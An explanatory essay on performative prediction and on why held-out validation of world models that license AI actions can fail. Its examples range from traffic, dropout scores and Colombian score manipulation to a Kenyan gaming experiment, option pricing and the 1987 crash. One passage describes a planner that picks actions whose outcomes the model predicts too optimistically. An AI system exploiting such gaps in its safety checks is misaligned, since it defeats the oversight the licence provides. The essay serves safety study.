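# Validating world models whose use changes the system they predict

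## What it means for a predicted system to respond to the prediction

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes what it predicts, because people or systems act on it. For example, a forecast that train tickets will run short can cause the shortage by prompting travellers to buy early. An eclipse forecast is not performative, because it has no effect on the eclipse. Economists and sociologists have argued about such effects since the 1920s, and they have recently become a problem for AI safety. Some proposals would let an AI act only when a model of the world predicts that the action is acceptable. Any people, markets or institutions in that world may respond to what the AI does, but the model is based on data from before the AI began acting.

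### World models and licensing

A world model is a mathematical or learned model that predicts what will happen in the world if someone takes a given action. It is usually written as a probability p(s′ | s, a), the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ under action a. Unlike an ordinary forecast, its prediction depends on the action. GraphCast, a learned weather model, projects hundreds of atmospheric variables forward in time but does not choose interventions, so *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) does not count it as an agentic world model.

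Licensing an action means permitting an AI to take it because a world model predicts that the result will meet a safety requirement. The AI proposes an action, the world model predicts a range of outcomes, and a checker compares those outcomes with the requirement, such as keeping the probability of an injury below one in a million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a demanding version in which the check produces a mathematical guarantee.

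A planner that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes can choose badly when the predictions are wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a robot approaching an obstacle that it cannot see. If the robot's internal state has lost the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path and the planner accepts an unsafe action. The paper also points out that a planner searching through many actions tends to favour the ones whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Errors therefore need not average out. Even if the model is right about ninety-nine of a hundred candidate actions, the planner may choose the one it is wrong about.

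### Verification, validation and the held-out test

A licence needs both verification, which checks that the action meets the requirement within the world model, and validation, which checks that the model fits the world. A proof can settle verification without validating the model. For example, an engineer whose model of a bridge omits the wind can prove without error that the bridge stands in that model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold relative to the world model, and add that people must be able to trust the model's correctness, ideally because they can read and understand it.

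For a learned model, much of that trust comes from testing on held-out data. The modellers set aside some past cases, fit the model to the rest, and then compare its predictions with the outcomes in the held-out cases. If future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, the error rate on the held-out cases estimates the future error rate. With 10,000 independent held-out cases, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true rate.

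The argument depends on the phrase "from the same source." *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the research field of that name, states the assumption in its standard form, that examples come independently from one fixed probability distribution. Distribution shift occurs when the data met in use follow a different distribution from the data used for training and testing. The assumption is often close enough to true. For example, classifying cells on a microscope slide does not change the cells, and a classifier that did well on last year's slides will probably do well on this year's if the laboratory keeps its equipment and its patients are much the same.

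### The recommended road

A route prediction can become wrong because drivers act on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a crowd leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation system recommends a small country road that looks faster. So many drivers take it that the road fills up and is no longer the fastest way home.

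Suppose 1,000 cars leave the concert, and the blocked main road takes 30 minutes. The country road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 20 cars on it. On similar evenings in the past, about 100 drivers, mostly locals, took the country road, and the trip took 15 minutes. A model fitted to those evenings predicts 15 minutes and is accurate to within a minute on held-out evenings. When the navigation system shows this prediction to everyone, 600 drivers take the country road, and the trip takes 10 + 600/20 = 40 minutes. The forecast is 25 minutes too low, and the advice to take the country road is also wrong, because the main road has 500 fewer cars than before and now takes less than 30 minutes.

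The modellers ran the held-out test correctly, but about 100 drivers took the country road on every evening in their record, and none of those evenings had 600. A longer record of such evenings would have made the 15-minute estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 40 minutes.

The 500 extra drivers are the response, which is the change in the predicted system caused by using the model or a policy it justifies (a rule for which action to take in each situation). Kehrenberg and colleagues use the concert as an illustration, so it shows how a response can arise but doesn't measure how large responses are on real roads.

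### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Data can look different after deployment for several reasons, and they do not all threaten a world model in the same way.

A world model with the right causal structure already includes the effect of a single action, since its purpose is to predict the consequences of actions. In the invented example, that effect is the three seconds that one more car adds to every trip on the country road. Lending is a less trivial case. A bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely still. Perdomo and colleagues use this as an example of performative prediction, and it is a real problem for a model whose only input is the applicant's finances. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that the bank could perhaps avoid the problem by predicting default separately for each interest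 rate it might charge. A world model already makes separate predictions for each possible action. It still needs data in which comparable applicants paid different rates, but that is a familiar problem of causal inference and would exist even if no applicant knew about the model.

The same bank has a harder problem once its customers adapt to the pattern of its decisions. Some of them change their payment habits to score better, which weakens the old link between payment habits and default. They are responding to the policy as a whole rather than to any single loan, so a model can be correct about the effect of each loan under the old policy and still not describe how borrowers behave now. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar possibility for self-driving cars. If a car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its makers may conclude that failures are probably rarer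 than one per million miles. That conclusion could stop being true if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, even if the car brakes and steers just as it did in the test.

People can react to a published forecast without any action by the forecaster. The navigation system only displayed a travel time, and drivers decided for themselves how to respond. If the 15-minute estimate had been kept private, it would have come true. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, recounts how the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished in 1954 between private predictions, which have no influence on events, and public ones, which can have a great deal. Secrecy is of limited use to someone licensing an AI's actions, however. It can prevent reactions to the forecast, but people who deal with the AI every day can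 learn how it behaves without seeing the predictions behind its behaviour.

Data can also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. A new housing estate puts more cars on the country road, whatever the navigation system recommends. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts the ageing of a hospital's population, which is a change from outside, with a triage system that alters when patients choose to arrive. The two can look the same in the logs, because the model's errors grow in both cases and the engineers retrain it on newer data. Retraining is a reasonable answer to slow drift, because next month resembles last month. But when the model itself is changing the data, each retrained version is deployed into conditions that the previous version shaped, and may change them again. Telling drift from response requires some idea of what would have happened without the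 model, which the logs of a system in use everywhere do not contain.

Testing a model on held-out past data is least reliable when the system adapts to a policy or reacts to a forecast. A causal model of single actions leaves out both responses, and even a large amount of data from before deployment may contain neither.

### A comet and a bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) contrasts natural and social prediction using Halley's comet and a fictional bank. The comet follows the same orbit whatever astronomers predict. The Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. A bank cannot pay all its depositors at once, however sound its assets, so each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to hurry, and within two days the bank is insolvent, as the rumour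 claimed.

Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that prompts behaviour which makes the belief come true. In a footnote, he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. In today's broader usage, a prediction is self-fulfilling if its use makes the predicted outcome more likely and self-negating if its use makes that outcome less likely. The concert forecast was self-negating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the self-fulfilling example of a video site that displays a video prominently because it predicts a visitor will like it, which raises the chance of a click. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, would reserve the term for cases in which at least some of the people involved don't realise that their own belief produced the outcome. That restriction suits sociological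 explanations of panics and prejudice, but it matters less for validation, because a bank that fully understands how its high interest rates affect borrowers still has default data that those rates helped to produce.

Merton also saw that the person who spread the rumour can cite the bank's closure as proof of having been right all along, though the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. Comparing that forecast with the outcome would count it as correct. Two hospital examples from Fybish and Susnjak show that such comparisons can make a prediction look either worse or better than it was. In the first, a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The prediction looks wrong because it led to care that helped the patient. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors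 withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction looks right whether or not treatment would have worked. In each example, the prediction affects the outcome through a single action, and a model that predicted the outcome with and without the treatment could in principle handle both.

Merton thought that predictions could change what they predict only in human affairs. The philosopher Karl Popper, who called this the Oedipus effect, at first thought it distinguished the social sciences from the natural ones. He later gave up that view because expectations can affect outcomes in biology too. Validation does not depend on who was right. Predicting a comet's return does not change its orbit because nothing connects the forecast to the orbit. A forecast can affect a system through people who think about it or through any machine that takes it as an input.

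### From Morgenstern to machine learning

Twenty years before Merton's article, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had used the same worry to argue against economic forecasting in general. He held that a forecast published with enough authority causes economic activity that affects the outcome, so theory and statistics alone could never predict the economy's course. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes in Dover, Holmes should get off earlier, but if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. The argument shows that a public forecast disturbs its target, but not that every public forecast must be wrong. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave conditions under which a correct public forecast exists.

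In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, the investor George Soros (2014) calls the wider phenomenon reflexivity. People in a market try both to understand it and to change their position in it. These activities interfere with each other because the facts people are trying to understand depend partly on what they do. Soros contrasts "It is raining", which is true or false whatever anyone believes, with "I love you", which may change how the listener feels. The listener's answer may then change how the speaker feels, so saying the sentence can affect whether it is true. In a reflexive system, members respond in this way to beliefs and models about the system. Soros says that nobody has analysed such feedback rigorously, but he overlooks the 1954 papers, and his essay offers no way to measure how strong the feedback is in a given case.

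Machine learning developed with little of this thinking and assumed that its data came from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020 by letting the distribution of the data depend on which model is in use, written D(θ) for a model with parameters θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress one difference between this setting and Morgenstern's. Morgenstern worried about a single authoritative forecast of the whole economy, whereas a lending or recommendation model makes a separate prediction about each person, and the shift in the data is the sum of many individual reactions. The framework is deliberately narrow. It covers only changes caused by deployment, and in its basic form the same model always produces the same distribution, however often it has been used before.

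The Physical Intelligence Team warn that a model with a good record of predicting a large social system may not reliably predict the effects of interventions, because people may respond strategically to the model. They would confine social world models to bounded systems, such as small teams or narrowly defined institutional processes, with set participants, rules and time horizons. This caution is sensible, but people within a bounded system can still respond to a prediction. Merton's bank failed within two days even though it had a known list of depositors and fixed rules for withdrawals.

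## How people respond when a model guides decisions about them

A model that guides decisions about people can change its own data through treatment, strategic adaptation or habituation. In treatment, someone acts on a prediction and changes what happens to the person, as when a school tutors a student whom a model has flagged. In strategic adaptation, people change the information available to the model to get a better decision. Habituation is less deliberate. People who often encounter an automated system get used to how it behaves and start to act differently around it. A response can change the model's input features (facts about a person or situation), the outcome it predicts, or both.

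### Treatment: when a score decides who gets help

Treatment occurs when a person or institution acts on a score and changes the outcome, while the features used to compute the score stay the same. Help makes a predicted failure less likely, while worse terms make it more likely, as when the bank charges a higher interest rate or a hospital withdraws care from a patient whom a model expects to die. The effect appears only when the outcome does, which may take weeks for a hospital readmission and takes years for a school diploma.

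*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the Dropout Early Warning System that Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran for middle-school students from 2012 to 2023. At the start of each school year, the system used more than 40 facts about each student, including exam scores, family income and school size, to estimate the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The state was trying to prevent the failures that the system predicted. School staff could log on to see each student's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. About 11% of students were labeled high risk and 6% moderate risk. The department advised schools to attend to the high-risk students first.

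Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 students from four year groups. The system ranked the students' risk well, as nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. Those figures cannot show whether the labels helped anyone, because students with high-risk labels were already more likely to drop out.

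To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. A student got the high-risk label if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, fell below 0.785, which put the cutoff at a score of about 0.755. Students scoring 0.754 and 0.756 are alike in almost every respect, but only the first goes to the top of the school's list. If the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, the label is the likely cause.

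The estimated jump was 4.8 percentage points in favour of the students with the high-risk label (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). For moving from low to moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both estimates are in the intended direction but are compatible with no effect. The uncertainty is large because the comparison includes only students very close to a cutoff, 1,888 of them in the high-risk case. The analysis excluded districts that never logged on, so simple neglect of the system does not explain the result.

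An effect of 4.8 points would matter to the students concerned. Perdomo and colleagues note that it roughly equals the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But comparing students on the two sides of the line could also overstate the total benefit. If a counsellor has time for only one of two similar students and the label decides which one gets help, graduation rates on the two sides will differ even though the school has helped no more students than before.

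The labels may have done so little for several reasons. The department told schools which students to look at first but not what to do next, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. About a third of districts did not regularly log on. Labelling students could also do little about most causes of dropping out. The researchers built a model that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students it ranked lowest, 68% graduated, compared with 61% for a model that also used facts about individuals. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems, in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 students, found a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes measured.

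A model's errors alone don't show how people responded to its forecasts, because successful help and ordinary forecasting error can produce the same gap between forecasts and outcomes. In Wisconsin's records, the scores were much too pessimistic. White students with a predicted graduation chance of about 35%, for example, actually graduated about 80% of the time. But the estimated effect at the cutoff is below 12 percentage points even at the top of its confidence interval, and the gap is 45 points. Unless help worked far better for students with very low scores than for those near the cutoff, most of the gap was ordinary forecasting error.

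Any response would also have been slow to affect the model. The department retrained it every year, but on students whose graduation outcomes were already known. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and the first available scores date from 2013–14. If schools changed how they used the labels in 2016, the change could therefore have taken years to show up in the training data.

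### Strategic adaptation and Goodhart's law

People adapt strategically when they believe a decision depends on something they can change. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, and Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. A family that finds this out can buy books, which raises the prediction and may affect a university's decision, but the student learns nothing from the books if they go unread.

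Adaptation of this kind changes the features but not the outcome. Other adaptation changes both, as when a student who studies for an exam raises the mark and also learns the subject. Fybish and Susnjak note that researchers usually model strategic behaviour as a change in features only. Even when only the features change, they can become less informative. Once many families have bought books for show, a full bookcase is weaker evidence of a good student than it was in the training data.

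Colombia's poverty scores changed abruptly after local officials learned how they were calculated. In the 1990s the government began a door-to-door survey, the Census of the Poor, and used the answers to score each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. Municipal officials ran the interviews and learned the scoring formula some time after July 1997. A sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores at the cutoff of 47, with many more families just below it than just above.

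Several details point to manipulation rather than a change in poverty. Separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score, showed no such break. Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of the families with these suspicious answers, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores. The cheaters had mostly changed the answers and left the official software to compute the score, so a check that the software worked correctly would have found nothing wrong.

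Much of the response seems to have come from officials, although some families were also said to hide or lend out their possessions. The break was larger where elections for mayor were closer, which is consistent with politicians trading eligibility for votes. It seemed smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers to keep watch. Before the formula became known, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians carried out more interviews around election time. The scores began to change once people understood that they determined who qualified. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, report that the manipulation corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

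The altered answers also spoiled a method for measuring the effect of treatment. A regression discontinuity design works only if people just above and just below the cutoff are alike. In Colombia, the families just below the cutoff of 47 included many whose answers someone had altered, so comparing them with the families just above would have mixed the effect of health insurance with the effect of having connections at the town hall. Wisconsin's design was safer because the state calculated the scores from its own records and students had no obvious way to move across the cutoff.

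### An experiment on gaming in Kenya

The Colombian records show that manipulation happened but not how much each person would change their behavior for a given reward. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Nairobi that measured this directly. The researchers gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated lenders that use such data to decide who gets a small loan. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had outstanding loans from such lenders. Because the researchers could not legally lend money, they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

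The experiment had three kinds of week. In control weeks, payment did not depend on phone use, so the app recorded people's natural behaviour. In the second kind, the app paid for a single activity, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. In the third, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted that the participant was, for instance, a high earner. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw how much each call or text would add to or subtract from their payment.

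The researchers described the response with a simple model. Suppose that someone naturally sends x₀ texts a week and that the rule pays β cents for each text. Sending x texts instead costs the person effort worth ½c(x − x₀)², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The person gains most by choosing

x = x₀ + β/c.

The shift in behavior grows with the reward and shrinks with the difficulty. One rule for predicting income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The estimated difficulty was 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls. The formula therefore predicts about 11 fewer texts a week but only about one more call, even though the reward per call is larger. Participants who saw an income rule sent about 17 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls, but both averages are so noisy that there may have been no change.

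A shift in behaviour can make a prediction less accurate when some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the modeller could correct for it with a constant, and the ranking of people would stay the same. But the participants at the 90th percentile of this ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, so a low number of texts could mean either a high income or skill at gaming the app. Manipulation can even improve a prediction if the people who find it easiest are the ones the decision-maker wants to select.

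Across all the characteristics the app tried to predict, showing people the rule increased the typical payment error of standard rules by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues also tested rules designed to account for people's responses, which put less weight on behaviour that was easy to change. When people saw these rules in full, the error was $4.13, or 9.3% above that of the undisclosed standard rules. The difference between the two kinds of disclosed rule was statistically significant for all characteristics together, but not for income alone.

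People who saw only the offer mostly failed to game the model, and their estimated changes in behaviour went against the rewarded direction 61% of the time. Among those who saw the rule, 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction. So an incentive to game a model may do little until people learn how the model works. However, a weekly experiment gives them little time to learn, and someone with more at stake can spend longer on it. The researchers cite a news report of a fraudster who studied a lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. After working out the lender's rules, the fraudster took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

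The experiment also tested whether a model of the response can predict its size. For the rules designed to resist gaming, the predicted error under disclosure was $4.02, close to the observed $4.13. For the standard rules, the predicted error was $7.78, but the observed error was $4.64. The model correctly predicted which kind of rule would do better but greatly overestimated the error of the standard rules. A model of human behaviour therefore also has to be validated when it is added to a world model.

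All this evidence comes from small weekly payments in one city, and the phone data predicted income and intelligence only weakly even before anyone tried to manipulate it. The 23% is therefore not a general estimate of the loss from disclosure. But participants changed their actual calls and texts for real money, so the experiment is stronger evidence than a survey about what people might do.

### Habituation and self-driving cars

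Habituation happens when people learn what a system does by meeting it repeatedly and adjust their behaviour, even without a score or a published rule. Suppose that a self-driving car always brakes when another driver cuts in front of it. Cutting in front of a human driver risks a collision or a quarrel, but a commuter who meets the car every morning may learn that it always gives way. A pedestrian may learn the same thing by stepping off the kerb. The car then meets smaller gaps and more sudden crossings than it did in testing. These situations are the model's features, and as they change, the outcome, which is the rate of collisions, may change too.

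It is hard to know in advance whether people's adaptation to self-driving cars will make collisions more or less common. People may keep well away from the cars at first and become less cautious once they are familiar, in which case early tests would make the roads look safer than they later become. They might also learn that the cars brake earlier than a human would and leave more room behind them, which would prevent some collisions. How quickly people adapt depends on how often they meet the cars. A test fleet of ten vehicles in a large city gives most residents little chance to learn how the cars behave, so a long period of safe testing could pass before people had really begun to adapt.

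Dalrymple and colleagues warned of this kind of change when they wrote that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars. In a 2020 study, Peng Liu and colleagues used questionnaires to ask whether drivers were ready to bully automated vehicles, so they recorded stated intentions rather than behaviour on the road. Drivers may admit to impulses they never act on, or promise to be polite and then cut in when they are late for work. A driving simulator records actions, but people may drive differently in it because nobody can be hurt.

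The Kenyan experiment gives some idea of how well hypothetical answers match behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would change their phone use for money. The difficulty implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the difficulty measured in the experiment. They were predicting strangers' phone use, so the figure does not carry over to people predicting their own driving. It is still a reason to use surveys to find possible responses rather than to measure them.

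The Colombian case and the lending fraud support one part of the argument, that people can learn how a system works from its decisions. Colombians learned that an interview alone would not get them insurance, and the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards inferred a lender's secret rules from its answers. But they had money to gain, while a driver who cuts in gains a few seconds. To find out whether that is enough for drivers to learn how self-driving cars behave, researchers would have to watch the same junctions over many months and compare the gaps that drivers take in front of self-driving and ordinary cars, since drivers may become more aggressive towards everyone.

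### What makes a response strong or negligible

The size of a treatment effect is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of people the model flags, how much the flag raises their chance of getting help, and how much the help benefits them. Suppose that a high-risk label raises a student's chance of getting a tutor by 30 percentage points, and that a tutor raises the chance of graduating by 10 points. The label then raises the graduation rate of the students who receive it by 3 points. If they are 11% of all students, the statewide rate rises by about a third of a point. If any one of the three numbers is close to zero, the effect is negligible, however accurate the predictions are. An effect that was negligible in the past can also grow without any change to the model. If Wisconsin had hired a tutor for every student with a high-risk label, the second number would have risen at once,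 and the effect might have risen with it.

How much people adapt strategically depends on the reward, how hard the feature is to change, and whether they know or can discover what the model rewards. Lying is often the easiest change, since a household that wants to look poor can deny owning a television instead of selling it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. A feature from an independent record, such as a tax return, is harder to change, but the Colombian case shows that this protection fails if the people who keep the record want the same result as the people it describes.

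It also matters whether people respond separately or someone can respond on behalf of many. Each Kenyan participant controlled one phone, whereas a Colombian mayor's office could alter the answers of thousands of families and had a reason to do so as soon as the formula arrived. An average over individuals, taken before then, would not have shown what one office could do.

Whether a response is small enough to ignore depends on what the prediction is for. A change of a third of a percentage point in the graduation rate would hardly affect a school budget. But a rare response can matter for safety. If a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 100,000 because the car has always stopped before, the average trip would look the same. Yet if more than one in ten of those encounters ends in a serious injury, the car would fail a requirement that allows one serious injury per million trips.

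## How markets and regulators respond when many act on the same model

Students in Wisconsin and phone owners in Nairobi responded to models that other people used to judge them. In a financial market, traders use the models themselves, and many may use the same one. A small trader who sells because of a model's output hardly moves the price, but when much of the market does the same, the price falls and the lower price enters the model as new data.

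### An option formula and the prices it predicted

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right, without the obligation, to trade an asset at a fixed "strike" price on or before a set date. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option, and Robert C. Merton (son of the sociologist who invented the Last National Bank) published a more rigorous derivation. For a simple call on a share that pays no dividend, the formula is

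C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. Here S is the share price, K the strike price, r the riskless interest rate, T the time left and N the cumulative normal distribution. The last input, σ, is the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates.

The formula comes from a hedging argument. If the share moves by a small amount, the option's price moves by a known fraction of that amount. A trader who owns the option and sells short that fraction of a share is protected for the moment, and can remove all risk by adjusting the hedge continuously. A riskless position must earn the riskless interest rate, because otherwise traders could make guaranteed profits, and this requirement determines the option's price.

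Traders can look up every input except volatility, but they can run the formula backwards from an option's market price to find the volatility that would produce that price, called the implied volatility. If the formula is correct, all options on a share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices, because the share has only one volatility.

Black and Scholes at first found only an approximate fit between their model and prices in the informal New York options market. A student of Scholes found a worse fit on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973. By the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies in Chicago had become economically insignificant. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the theory succeeded because traders used it for arbitrage (trading on price discrepancies for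 a low-risk profit) and markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, rather than because it had discovered an existing pattern.

*An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how the arbitrage worked. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices to traders. If one option on a share traded above its price on the sheet and another traded below, a trader would sell the first and buy the second, which offset most of the risk. The selling lowered the first price and the buying raised the second, bringing both closer to the prices on the sheet.

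The assumptions of the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula were far from realistic in 1973. It assumed that trading was free, that investors could borrow without limit at the riskless rate, and that short selling carried no penalty. In practice, commissions were high and a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, limited buying shares on credit. Regulators then exempted options market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell options, from this limit if their shareholdings stayed close to the hedge the formula prescribed. Market makers could finance those hedges entirely with borrowed money, which made the formula's assumption about borrowing more realistic.

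### How the fit broke

Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, measured the formula's fit by taking two options that differed only in strike price and finding the single volatility at which the formula priced both most accurately. Whatever volatility a trader assumed, the formula had to misprice at least one of the two options by at least the error that remained. This error was around 2% for options on 30 large companies' shares in 1976–78. Rubinstein later applied the same measure to options on the S&P 500 share index, comparing calls with strike prices about 9% below and 9% above the index.

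| Year | Typical minimum error, S&P 500 index options |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

The figures for single shares and for the index come from different markets and do not form one series, but the model's fit clearly worsened within the index market. In 1986 implied volatility ran from about 18.5% at low strike prices to 17% at high ones, and in 1992 from about 19% to 12.5%. Puts with low strike prices pay out when the market collapses, and traders paid much more for them after the crash of October 1987. Rubinstein called this "crash-o-phobia" but offered the link to the crash as a hypothesis.

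### Did the formula cause the fit?

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, distinguishes several senses in which an economic theory can be performative. Generic performativity means only that people in the economy use the theory. Effective performativity means that their use of it affects the economy. Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that using the theory makes the economy more like the theory's description of it, and counterperformativity means that using it has the opposite effect.

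The last two resemble self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions. MacKenzie prefers the new names partly because Merton's term suggests that the effect depends on belief, but a formula built into software or a trading rule can move prices even if the people who use it doubt it or have never heard of it.

Only generic performativity is easy to establish. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, objects that markets already consist of people's actions, so saying that people "perform" economic theory may be too weak a claim to be interesting. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, claim that deployed machine-learning systems show at least effective performativity, citing examples from government. Their claim is too strong as a general rule, because Wisconsin's schools used dropout scores for years and the best estimates of the effect on graduation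 are compatible with zero.

MacKenzie rejects the idea at the other extreme, that traders could have made any formula come true by adopting it. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published a formula that gave half the correct price, option sellers who relied on it would have lost money systematically, and others would have traded against them. To last, a formula must still be accurate when traders use it, a condition that the theory of fixed points makes precise.

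Prices might have converged without the formula. MacKenzie concedes that a closer fit after adoption is consistent with Barnesian performativity but does not prove it. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, attributes most of the convergence to the exchange. For options on McDonald's shares, implied volatility exceeded recent actual volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the Chicago exchange opened and by 1.2 points afterwards. The gap narrowed soon after the opening, and Mixon found little sign of a break at other dates, such as when Texas Instruments advertised a calculator that could compute the formula.

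Mixon nevertheless accepts that Barnesian performativity occurred, with the model in a supporting role. The timing cannot separate the formula's effect from the exchange's, because both appeared in 1973. The series also covers only one company and measures the general level of option prices, whereas Rubinstein's test compares options with different strike prices. A busy exchange could make every option cheaper without making their implied volatilities equal. In Mixon's older data, options sold in New York in the 1870s already had implied volatilities that varied with the strike price, so the close fit of 1986 may have been the exception.

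*On Performativity* (Brisset, 2017) goes further and argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, citing the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world never matched the theory. The argument is persuasive for shares but less so for options. Traders who followed Black's sheets could push option prices towards the formula, but their option trades could not make share prices follow the smooth random walk that the formula assumes. Option prices agreed with the formula in 1986 even though this assumption was false, so a test on that year's option prices would not have exposed the error.

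### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

If shares and cash can cancel the risk of an option, they can also imitate one. Portfolio insurers used this to protect large funds against a fall in prices without buying puts. Suppose a fund owns a million shares and imitates a put whose value rises by 30 cents for each dollar the share price falls. The fund sells 300,000 shares. As the price drops, the put becomes more sensitive, and once its value rises by 50 cents for each dollar, the fund must have sold 500,000 shares in total. The fall in price has made it sell another 200,000.

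A single fund can safely follow a model that tells it to sell as prices fall. Danielsson and Shin (2002) report in *Endogenous Risk* that by October 1987 about $100 billion followed formal portfolio insurance programmes, roughly 3% of the value of the stock market. Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October the market fell by around 10%. The insurers' models implied $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend, leaving about $8 billion still to sell when trading opened on Monday. That day the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. The S&P 500 fell about 20%, and futures on it, which normally move in step with the index, fell 29%.

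In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford reserve that term for cases in which using a model undermines its postulates. Portfolio insurance fits this definition well because it relies on trading at the current price without changing it, and the insurers' sales were large enough to make that impossible.

It is less certain how much of the crash the insurers caused, because nobody can rerun that Monday without them. The official inquiry, the Brady Commission, blamed portfolio insurance and similar techniques for the size and speed of the fall. Danielsson and Shin argue that the insurers' three per cent share of the market, which seems small for such an effect, leaves out informal versions of the same strategy, such as standing orders to sell once a price drops to a set level.

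### Risk limits as licences

Banks already use validated risk models to determine which actions they may take. The usual measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a position should exceed on only, say, one trading day in a hundred. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, allowed banks to use their own value-at-risk models to calculate the capital they needed against trading positions. A lower measured risk let a bank hold a larger position with the same capital. The bank needed its supervisor's approval and had to compare the model's daily figures with about 250 days of actual results. Losses should exceed the figure on two or three of those days. Five or more such days could raise the bank's capital requirement, and ten led supervisors to presume that the model was faulty.

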